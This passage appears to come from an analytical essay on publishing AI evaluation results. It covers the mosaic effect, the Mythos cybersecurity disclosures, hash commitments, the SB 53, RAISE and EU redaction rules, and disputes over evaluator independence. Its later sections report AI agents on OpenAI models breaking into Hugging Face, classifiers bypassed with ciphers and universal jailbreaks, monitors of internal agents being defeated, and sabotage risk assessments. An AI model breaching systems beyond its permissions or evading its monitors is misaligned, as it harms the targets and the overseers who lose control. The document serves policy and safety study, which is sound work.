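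OpenAI hid o1's reasoning text and showed users a summary instead. Its reasons included competitive advantage, users' experience, and its wish to be able to monitor the reasoning. The text would have helped competitors, who could have trained their own models to imitate it step by step.

On January 20, 2025, about four months after OpenAI announced o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it reported scored slightly higher than o1 on the AIME. DeepSeek also published a paper explaining how it trained the model. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a model that had learned from ordinary text and rewarded it mainly for reaching correct answers, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. During this training, its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

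OpenAI's announcement of o1 may have helped DeepSeek work out the method, but DeepSeek had already been working on the problem for some time. In February 2024, seven months before the announcement, it published a paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. It released a preview of its reasoning model in November, ten weeks after the announcement, which is not long for a project started from nothing. The announcement could still have persuaded DeepSeek to put more people and chips into the research. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced a reasoning model on the same day as R1. Both companies may have been reacting to o1, or they may have been following the same published research.

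A third possibility is that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of this, but did not publish it at the time. DeepSeek later said that it had not done so deliberately, but that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers might have given R1 a better starting point, but they would not easily explain why R1-Zero improved during reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for getting its own answers right. Because OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning, DeepSeek could not simply have bought access to o1 and copied the steps.

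Outsiders can look for distillation by comparing models' mistakes, as Li did. Most pairs of models from different companies almost never gave the same wrong answer, but OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 gave the same one on about 8 of the 21 obscure questions that both got wrong. Li thought this worth following up but did not rule out an innocent explanation. Two models may have learned an error from the same web page, just as Morland and Manning may have picked up their shared mistakes about the hydrogen bomb from the same public material. Li's test also made Meta's Llama 3.1 70B look like the teacher of a surprising number of models, most likely because many developers had used it to generate training text.

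The public evidence best supports the explanation that R1 grew out of DeepSeek's own earlier work, probably with some encouragement from o1. R1 is therefore a doubtful example of a company losing a secret through its benchmark scores. The scores also added little once o1 was on sale, since DeepSeek could have paid for access and given it the exam. If OpenAI wanted to protect its lead, it had more reason to withhold the plots and the mention of reinforcement learning than the scores, because a customer could not have recovered them as easily by testing the model.

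When nobody outside the company can use a model, a published score may be a rival's first reliable sign that a capability is possible, months before a product would have shown it. Developers sometimes decide to publish anyway. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model, including a large improvement in cyber capabilities, before releasing the model.

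## Dangerous-capability results and machines that combine scattered facts

Criminals and hostile governments, as well as competitors, could learn from the Mythos results because the results concerned hacking. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues had considered this problem three years earlier in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They wanted developers to test models for dangerous capabilities and report the results, but thought the reports could do harm.

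A striking result might persuade someone to invest in a weapons program or a hacking operation. Shevlane and colleagues noted that, as with the first atomic bombs, knowing that something can be done may be more useful than any technical detail. Details of the tests can help more directly. Someone could use questions written to test for a dangerous skill to train a model in that skill. The techniques that testers use to draw a capability out of one model may also work on a similar one.

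Another reason to keep test questions private is that they could end up in a model's training data. The model may then learn to pass the test without becoming any safer, so the result would no longer show whether it is safe. This concern applies even without a mosaic effect or an attacker.

Shevlane and colleagues also worried that a company that learns it has fallen behind its rivals may rush its next release and spend less time on safety. This gives a developer a safety reason to withhold results it would otherwise keep secret for commercial reasons, so the two kinds of harm are not always separate. But the safety reason is persuasive only if the developer also keeps quiet about its other progress. A company that advertises its coding and mathematics scores has already shown its rivals how far ahead it is, so withholding its hacking scores would do little to slow them down.

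They suggested a compromise for reports between developers. A developer would promptly share any serious sign that a model was pursuing goals it shouldn't. For a dangerous capability, the developer would report only that the model had passed a threshold, and would wait until release to share more. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a rival would learn little about the developer's exact progress. But knowing that the model had passed the threshold may be what matters to someone deciding whether to start a hacking operation.

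### What each detail could add for an attacker

An evaluation summary can contain several kinds of detail, and they differ a good deal in their marginal contribution.

| Detail | What it could add for an attacker | When it adds little |
|---|---|---|
| That a capability exists | A reason to try, or to pay for better models and tools | Anyone can already buy a model with the same capability |
| How testers elicited it | A way to get the same behavior from another model | The method is obvious, or works only on a model the attacker can't use |
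| Which safeguards failed | A way past the protections on a model the attacker can use | The developer has fixed the safeguard |
| Which targets are weak | A place to attack | The owner has repaired the weakness and users have installed the repair |

The first detail is nearly impossible to take back once published. The last two lose most of their value to an attacker once someone fixes the problem, so a developer can often publish them later instead of withholding them permanently. How much caution the second requires depends on how hard the method was to find. Shevlane and colleagues advised more caution about techniques that had required creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation, for the same reason that the Energy Department withheld the Livermore physicists' reading list.

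Security researchers already delay disclosure in this way. When they find a flaw in a program, they tell its maintainers privately and publish the details after the maintainers have had time to fix it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar process for AI models. Developers and outside researchers would report dangerous capabilities to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to the agencies and companies best placed to defend against those capabilities, giving them as much time as possible to prepare before the public heard. This is a form of tiered access in which the tiers differ mainly in when they get the information.

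### What Anthropic and AISI published about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and published a technical account the same day. It gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could start repairing important software before other models had similar capabilities.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) disclosed the first detail in the table. They reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. In one test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while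 Mythos produced 181. They disclosed in a footnote that the test left out some of the browser's normal defenses.

They also described how they elicited the capability. They gave an ordinary coding agent a short request to find a vulnerability, ran many copies on different files, and had another copy check the reports. An attacker probably learned little from this description. Stanislav Fort, who works at AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, recognized the method as very close to what his company and others already used (Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*).

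The main thing Anthropic withheld was the list of vulnerable programs. Over 99 percent of the vulnerabilities that the model had found were still unrepaired, and Carlini and colleagues gave no details of those. They instead published totals and averages, which let readers judge how serious the problem is without directing an attacker to any particular program. Professional reviewers had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases. If that rate held for the rest, they wrote, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities. However, the 198 may not be typical, because Anthropic sent its most severe findings to the reviewers first.

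The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025. AISI also tested Mythos on a simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI stressed that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. Because the network was simulated, AISI could publish the scores without exposing the owner of a real network.

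The model failed AISI's second simulation, which was of an industrial control system. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that a newer version later completed it in three of ten attempts. Not everyone realized there were two versions. Some skeptics thought Mythos was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traced this view partly to tests of the earlier, weaker version. The version number would not have helped an attacker, but without it readers could draw the wrong conclusion from a correct score.

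Anthropic also had to decide whom to warn privately. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) called it sensible to start with the largest software vendors, because models do best on widely used software like theirs, but noted that industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software would remain exposed. Mythos on its own was probably worse at attacking these, but an attacker who knew the field could make up for this. A small manufacturer of such systems was unlikely to be a Glasswing partner, so the public announcement may have been the only warning it got. This is a reason to announce that a capability exists, even though doing so may encourage attackers.

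### Commitments to undisclosed vulnerabilities

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding details made some of their claims hard to verify. They therefore published cryptographic commitments to 15 documents, each describing a vulnerability or containing an exploit that they could not yet disclose.

A commitment relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always produces the same string, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different one. Anthropic used a public standard called SHA-3, with strings of 224 bits. If d is the secret document and H is the hash function, the procedure is as follows:

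1. Anthropic calculates h = H(d) and publishes h.
2. The maintainers repair the vulnerability.
3. Anthropic publishes d.
4. Anyone can calculate H(d) and compare it with h. If they match, Anthropic had exactly that document when it published h.

This works because cheating by either side would take far more attempts than any computer could make. A reader would need about 2²²⁴ attempts to find a file matching h by trial and error. To swap documents later, Anthropic would have to prepare two with the same hash in advance, which would take about 2¹¹² attempts.

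Anthropic can prove it had the document only by revealing it. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues wrote, the files "could be empty". A match would not show that the document is correct, since anyone can commit to a mistaken report. But once the document is public, other researchers can test its claims on an old copy of the software. The 15 commitments also covered only a small part of the thousands of vulnerabilities Anthropic said it had found.

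A commitment can also leak the secret if the secret is easy to guess. Suppose a developer commits to a benchmark score between 0 and 100 percent, given to one decimal place. There are only 1,001 possible scores, so a reader can hash them all in an instant and see which one matches. The hash would confirm a guess much as an official objection could confirm an account of the hydrogen bomb. A detailed vulnerability report is much safer to commit to, because a reader would have to guess every word. The usual remedy for easily guessed secrets is to add a long random string to the document before hashing it.

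Anthropic promised to reveal each document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainer. In April, outsiders could not calculate these deadlines because they did not know when Anthropic had sent each report. Anthropic has since set up a public ledger that makes the deadlines easier to follow. Each entry shows only a hash and a date until Anthropic has notified the maintainer. The ledger then adds the severity and the date of discovery, and names the project last. However, the date of each commitment comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the hash appeared, and a hash can prove that Anthropic had a document only from the day someone outside the company could have seen the hash.

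According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company never removes a hash, although it may mark a finding as withdrawn or duplicate. If hashes could be removed, a developer could publish hashes of a thousand guesses, reveal the ten that were right, and delete the rest. The same method would work for other AI safety documents. A company could publish a redacted evaluation with a hash of the full version, and an auditor or court that later received the full version could check it against the hash. The hash would not show whether the company had good reasons for the redactions.

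### Attempts to reproduce the findings

Anthropic publicly described only a few of the vulnerabilities, after the software's maintainers had repaired them. These descriptions allowed two security companies to test whether models that anyone could use would find the same flaws. Both companies sell AI security systems and so have an interest in showing that Mythos is not essential.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on five cases. Both models found two of the flaws in all three attempts. Opus 4.6 also found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both models got only part of the way on the other two cases. Vidoc Security did not try to reproduce the full exploit that Anthropic had described for one of the flaws, so the test covers finding flaws but not exploiting them.

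The models also had help from Anthropic's disclosures. Vidoc knew that a particular file had contained a serious flaw and told the models to examine it. According to Anthropic, its search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. Knowing where to look could therefore have cut the cost by a factor of up to about 400. The true saving is probably smaller, since the search also produced several dozen other findings and a single run on the right file might have failed.

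Fort gave small, cheap models even more help by isolating the code that contained each flaw and asking them to assess it. All eight found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a major result, but only one of eight recovered the full reasoning behind the OpenBSD flaw. Fort said that his experiments did not show that such models could find and exploit a flaw on their own.

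After a reader's challenge, he also showed six of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code. They had reported a flaw in the original in all 18 runs, but they also reported one in the repaired code in 12 runs out of 18. An alarm from models like these says very little unless someone already knows where to look. If one piece of code in a thousand contains a serious flaw, the chance that a flagged piece really has one is

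(0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 12/18) ≈ 0.0015,

or 0.15 percent, compared with 0.1 percent before the alarm. This treats one function as typical of all code, so it is only an illustration, and the best of Fort's models made no mistakes in either direction. But it shows why a list of weak targets would have been the most useful thing Anthropic could give an attacker. Someone with a mediocre model and a good hint could find what would otherwise take an excellent model or a great deal of checking.

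By June, Epoch AI had weighed this public evidence against the benchmarks and concluded that Mythos was clearly better at building exploits than earlier models, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. It was less sure about finding vulnerabilities. Serious vulnerabilities reported at 21 notable organizations rose to 262 percent above the 2025 average in May, but Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, tried Mythos, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI did not need details of any unrepaired flaw to reach these conclusions.

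### Whether language models make assembly cheap

People who make the mosaic argument have usually assumed a patient, expert adversary, because sorting through scattered facts is slow work. If a language model can do that work, many more people could assemble a mosaic.

Repaired vulnerabilities offer some of the best evidence. When maintainers fix an open-source program, the change is public, and a skilled reader can work out from it what was wrong while anyone who hasn't installed the repair is still exposed. Carlini and colleagues wrote that turning such a change into a working exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. They gave Mythos a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux operating system. It chose 40 that looked promising and produced working exploits for more than half of those 40 without further human help. In a few cases it used published explanations, so not all of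 the work was original. Even so, maintainers can no longer count on much time between publishing a repair and the first attacks, whether or not they explain what the repair is for.

The experiments in *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) resemble the mosaic effect more closely. A developer might try to make a model safer by removing a dangerous fact from its training data. Treutlein and colleagues wanted to know whether the model could still infer the fact from hints scattered across other documents. In one of their five tasks, they trained a model on statements of the distance between an unnamed city and various known cities. One distance places the unnamed city on a circle around a known city, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third shows which point is right. After training, the model could say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it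 without writing out any reasoning. Other tasks included inferring that a coin was biased from separate flips, and stating a mathematical function after seeing only pairs of inputs and outputs.

The method sometimes worked even when putting the same examples directly into the model's prompt did not. But it was unreliable, particularly for smaller models and complicated facts. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, though both are now old models. The tasks were also artificial, because the researchers supplied many consistent hints about one fact, while anyone assembling a real secret has to find a few relevant hints among many irrelevant and mistaken ones. *Connecting the Dots* called for more realistic tests.

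*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) later studied a related ability, using facts from earlier training to explain new observations. After training on descriptions of fictional chatbots, GPT-4o could sometimes name the right chatbot when shown typical answers. The paper also cited earlier findings that models absorb more from sources that other training data has shown to be reliable. The experiments so far don't show that a model can do this well with real documents. If one could, it would weaken the government's argument in the *Progressive* case that public sources disagreed and nobody could tell which was right.

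In a more practical test, described in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used language models to match anonymous writers' accounts to other accounts belonging to the same person. The models picked out identifying details from ordinary posts, searched for likely matches and then compared the best candidates. In the most favorable setting, they found 68 percent of the true matches, and 90 percent of their identifications were correct. For 1,000 people with a match to find, that would mean about 680 correct identifications and 76 wrong ones. The best older method found almost no matches at that level of accuracy. The researchers needed accounts whose owners they already knew, and some of these people had linked their accounts publicly, so more careful people may be harder to identify.

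Each detail in those posts was harmless enough to publish. The work of putting the details together had protected the writers, and the models removed much of that work. An agency that blacks out names before releasing records under FOIA relies partly on the same protection.

When AI makes scattered facts easier to combine, it can strengthen or weaken the case for withholding any one of them. More readers can make use of a given fragment, so releasing it may do more to expose the secret. But readers can also work out the secret from other fragments or discover it independently, which makes the release matter less. A hint about an unrepaired vulnerability is valuable when finding the flaw without it costs $20,000, but worth much less if better models reduce that cost to $100. An official who argues that AI makes a record more dangerous should therefore also consider what AI could find without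 it.

### From information to laboratory work

People who can assemble information may still be unable to use it. The clearest evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them biological tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use mid-2025 language models.

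Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is no evidence that the models lowered the completion rate, and only weak evidence that they had no effect. A rough 95 percent interval for the effect runs from a decrease of 9 percentage points to an increase of 6. The models could therefore have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it.

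The group that used the models did a little better on four of the five separate tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, though this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The models may have helped somewhat with individual steps, but they do not appear to have enabled many novices to complete the whole sequence.

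Both groups in the trial had the internet, so it directly measured what the models added. This makes it more informative than a test of whether a model can answer biology questions correctly. The trial does not show what a trained biologist could do with a model, what a novice could do with more time, or what any of the models released in 2026 would add. It also did not test the effect of disclosing an evaluation result. It suggests that novices in 2025 mainly lacked practical skill, which no document could supply. The Nth Country Experiment did not test the corresponding skills for nuclear weapons.

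Going from information to action takes far fewer steps in hacking than in biology, because an exploit is text and a model can run it to see whether it works. Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This is an anecdote about the developer's own employees, and a controlled trial might give a less impressive result. Still, the same published hint could plausibly do more harm in software than in biology. A developer deciding what to withhold from an evaluation summary therefore has to consider both what an attacker could learn from it and what else the attacker would need.

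## Redacted AI risk reports and the rules on redaction

California, New York and the European Union now have rules on what developers of the most advanced AI models must disclose about risk and what they may redact before disclosure. None of the rules mentions the mosaic effect, so their wording determines whether a developer may redact information that is harmless on its own but could become harmful when combined with other information.

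### What a developer may remove

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, imposes its full duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card.

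A developer may redact these documents when "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the full text for five years.

This description serves some of the same purpose as a Vaughn index, but a FOIA requester who doubts the index can sue, and a judge can read the withheld passages. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty when a large developer fails to publish a compliant document. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company that could owe it.

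New York's RAISE Act originally went further. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's summary, it required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division, hire an independent auditor every year, and publish a summary of the audit. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced these requirements with a redaction clause almost identical to California's. The new transparency and reporting rules take effect in January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), developers must describe and justify their redactions "where possible".

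In both states, the full text exists, but no official automatically receives it. An attorney general could presumably demand the original, but would first have to suspect an improper redaction from reading the redacted version. Neither state requires the developer to publish a hash that officials could use to check the original.

The European Commission's (2025) Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a rather different rule. Companies may redact the model reports they give the EU's AI Office only where national security laws require it. The rule is in the code's safety and security chapter, which the Commission says matters only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Companies sign the code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories covered by the chapter must give the AI Office a full report on a model by the time they put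 it on the market. If the office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit an interim report and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later.

The public gets a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company can remove anything that would undermine its safeguards, along with "sensitive commercial information". It does not have to mark or explain what it removed.

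| | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | The framework and summaries of risk assessments, with redactions | Summaries of the framework and the model report, where systemic risk makes them necessary |
| Grounds for removing something | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Protecting safeguards, protecting sensitive commercial information |
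| Duty to explain removals | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | None |
| Who receives the full text | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years | The AI Office, except where national security laws require redactions |

### Harmless items that might complete something

The phrase "necessary to protect" allows a mosaic argument. Suppose a risk report mentions which kind of text a monitoring system reads, and an attacker could combine this with a published paper to work out how to evade the system. Removing the detail may well be necessary to protect the developer's cybersecurity, even though the detail alone is harmless.

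But the word "necessary" also excludes many redactions. If readers can find the item elsewhere, or calculate it from figures the developer has published, redacting it protects nothing. And when two facts reveal a secret only in combination, as in the XOR example, withholding one of them is enough. A developer that wanted to redact both would have to give some reason to expect someone to discover one of them independently. On a natural reading, it is not enough that the developer cannot rule out that some reader has the missing fact.

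The trade-secret ground permits broader redaction. Trade secret law generally protects a valuable compilation even if every fact in it is public, so a developer can redact a combination of facts without claiming that any one of them is secret. The developer would still have to show that the combination itself was not generally known.

The EU wording is looser for the public summary. "Sensitive commercial information" covers more than trade secrets, and the code does not require each removal to be necessary. A company could cut an item that is harmless on its own because it might reveal something sensitive when combined with other information, and readers would not know that anything was missing. The company could not withhold the item from the AI Office on those grounds, because the office is entitled to the whole report. But if US officials classified a compilation of facts in the report,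 US national security law could require the company to withhold it from the office.

The California and New York laws also let a developer explain a redaction vaguely when a clear explanation would reveal the secret. This can be legitimate. If a developer wrote that it had removed a paragraph about how its classifier (a smaller model that screens for dangerous requests or answers) failed on encoded text, an attacker would learn almost as much from that explanation as from the paragraph itself. The FBI had the same difficulty with its search slips. However, a developer could nearly always state which of the five grounds it was relying on, so that readers would know whether the redaction protected the public or the company's lead. Naming one of five grounds conveys at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, and most of that concerns the developer's reasons.

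Lawmakers in both states did consider something close to the mosaic effect in a different part of the law. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model provides if it is already public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. The exclusion therefore depends on how much the model's answer adds to what is already public. If a model assembled scattered facts about a pathogen into a working plan, the exclusion would probably not apply, because the plan would not be public in a similar form even if every fact in it was.

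### Reports that go only to the state

SB 53 has a different rule for assessments of catastrophic risk from models that developers use internally. Large developers must send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services about every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made them publish the assessments. According to a California Legislature analysis, an amendment replaced publication with confidential summaries.

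The law exempts the summaries in full from California's public records act, along with reports of serious safety incidents. California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify such an exemption, and they wrote that these documents "may contain information that could threaten public safety" or compromise the response to an incident. This justification for blanket withholding has the same weakness as Reynolds's statement that a list of detainees "may reveal" the focus of an investigation, because a given report may contain no such information. Unlike FOIA, which has a segregability rule, the exemption doesn't require officials to release the harmless parts. New York's law has a similar exemption.

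A reasonable argument for confidentiality is that companies may be franker in a document that rivals and reporters will never read, and so tell the state things it would not otherwise learn. But this argument is about candor, and it would apply even if no reader could combine the reports with other information.

California must also publish an annual summary of safety incidents starting in 2027, and New York starting in 2028, with the details anonymized and aggregated. Officials may find it hard to keep the entries anonymous, because only a handful of developers are large enough to have an incident worth reporting and a reader could often match an entry to a news story. Officials could reduce this mosaic effect by grouping incidents into broad categories or waiting longer to describe them.

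A document may also lose its confidentiality when a state sends it to a federal agency. California can send incident reports to federal agencies, and New York can send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. A state law cannot exempt a federal agency's records from FOIA, so the agency would have to rely on one of FOIA's own exemptions to withhold them.

### What outside reviewers can see

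If no state official reads the unredacted text, an outside reviewer may be the only independent person who has seen more than the public version. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, has served as such a reviewer for Anthropic several times. In 2025, it reviewed a pilot of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, which assess whether a model might secretly undermine the company's work, for example by distorting safety research, inserting flaws into code or corrupting the data used to train its successor. In May 2026, it published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

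Charnock and colleagues write that Anthropic gave METR "pre-existing internal materials" and answered its questions in writing and in conversation. Such materials are better evidence than a briefing prepared for the review, because they were not written to persuade a reviewer. But Anthropic still chose what to share, and readers of the public report have neither the materials nor the answers. A redaction in such a report could hide a trade secret or the weakest step in the argument, and readers cannot always tell which from the surrounding text. The reviewer can help by stating which passages it read in full and whether the missing ones would change its conclusion. Readers then no longer have to rely on the developer's judgment alone, though they do have to trust the reviewer's.

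In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic did disclose significant information: staff had used the model widely during the later stages of its development, the company had set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before wide internal use, and employees reported an average fourfold gain in productivity. Anthropic could have made a plausible commercial case for redacting the productivity figure, which would greatly interest a rival. The figure is also some of the best public evidence of how much the model might speed up AI research.

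Reviewers with internal access can also test things that a developer could not safely describe in public. METR's David Rein spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given the British and American governments' AI testing institutes non-public versions of their classifiers. The institutes found ways past them, including requests hidden in ciphers and "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen their defenses. Publishing the classifiers would have let attackers run the same tests.

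The AI Office could see some of the raw evidence under the EU code. For each relevant evaluation, a company must supply at least five randomly chosen samples of what testers asked and what the model did. Random selection stops the company from picking flattering examples, but five is very few. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, the chance that at least one of five samples will show it is

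1 − (1 − p)⁵,

which is 41 percent for p = 0.1 and only 5 percent for p = 0.01. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a one-in-a-hundred problem, the AI Office would need 299 samples. It can ask for more, and the company must also provide any particular run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but the company decides which runs those are.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed making this kind of access routine. Auditors would see confidential information about a company's models, computing and decisions. They would publish a summarized or redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. A small part of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the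 lowest level, which represents the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

### Who controls what an evaluator publishes

A reviewer's access is of limited use to the public if the developer can decide what the reviewer reports. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters cited two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that they wanted strict editorial control as late as October 5.

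Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides establish a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

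These replies leave the companies a good deal of power. A right to approve a report is editorial control, even if it expires once the evaluator has earned some trust. Anthropic has named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one whose staff work inside the AI company. Anthropic said it was still working out what such evaluators could access and how they would report. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer also decides what is confidential, such a clause can give it nearly as much control as a right to approve the report.

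The companies' main fear was that embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. Redaction cannot prevent this kind of mosaic effect, because the person who combines the facts has seen them all. An evaluator might learn at one company that a training method failed and at another that a small change makes it work. Measures under discussion included having the company's employees watch the evaluators work and preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

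The second measure has a drawback if it applies to organizations as well as individuals. In May 2026 METR published the first assessment of the risks from models used internally at several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each given it access to their most capable internal models. An organization that could work with only one company at a time could not compare companies in this way. Using separate teams within an organization would do less damage, as would the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for people who move between auditing and industry.

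Another of Reuters' sources raised a harder problem, which is that the information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. In the EU code, the European Commission lists information that may show the AI Office how a model changes the overall level of risk, including a new architecture that makes training much more efficient, a scaling law that suggests new ways to improve capabilities, and a technique that makes it easier to train a model across separate sites. A competitor would pay a great deal for any of these, but a regulator needs them because each could put dangerous capabilities within reach of more developers. A summary that removed everything commercially valuable might leave the regulator with nothing to assess.

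Under the code, companies should also pass on outside evaluators' reports in a way that lets the evaluators control the publication of their findings. The code defines an independent evaluator as one free from the company's control in reaching conclusions. A company's demand to approve those conclusions would be hard to reconcile with this definition, but removing only a chip count probably would not be.

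### The report on the Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of a developer editing an outside report followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigate. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They told OpenAI about gaps in the data, but it gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. People who read a redacted report can't ask the developer for missing information in this way.

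OpenAI then redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, praised the access OpenAI had eventually given them, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. Their statement, as Reuters paraphrased it, leaves open whether the redactions removed anything important.

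They also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators in after serious incidents had affected their judgment in drafting, editing and redacting the report. OpenAI could have this effect without a veto. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A contract clause on editorial independence would not remove that pressure while developers can choose who evaluates them.

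A rule that evaluators may always disclose major redactions would still help. Suppose that one model in five has a serious problem, that evaluators always find it, and that developers remove half of these findings. If a published report mentions no problem, the chance that the model has one is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11.

Now suppose that evaluators must say whether the developer made major redactions, and that developers also make them, for innocent reasons, in 30 percent of the reports on sound models. A report with no major redactions and no reported problem is now completely reassuring. For a report with major redactions, the chance of a hidden problem is

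(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.29.

The notice lets readers tell which reports deserve suspicion without revealing any of the redacted text. It also gives a developer with nothing to hide a reason to redact less. Real evaluators miss things, so real reports would be less reassuring than in this example. The notice would also be much less useful if the developer decided which redactions counted as major.

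The wider dispute was unresolved when Reuters reported it. One Reuters source said that by October 8 the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved on from the earlier demands. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that AI executives signed in September includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

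### Disclosure about models used inside the company

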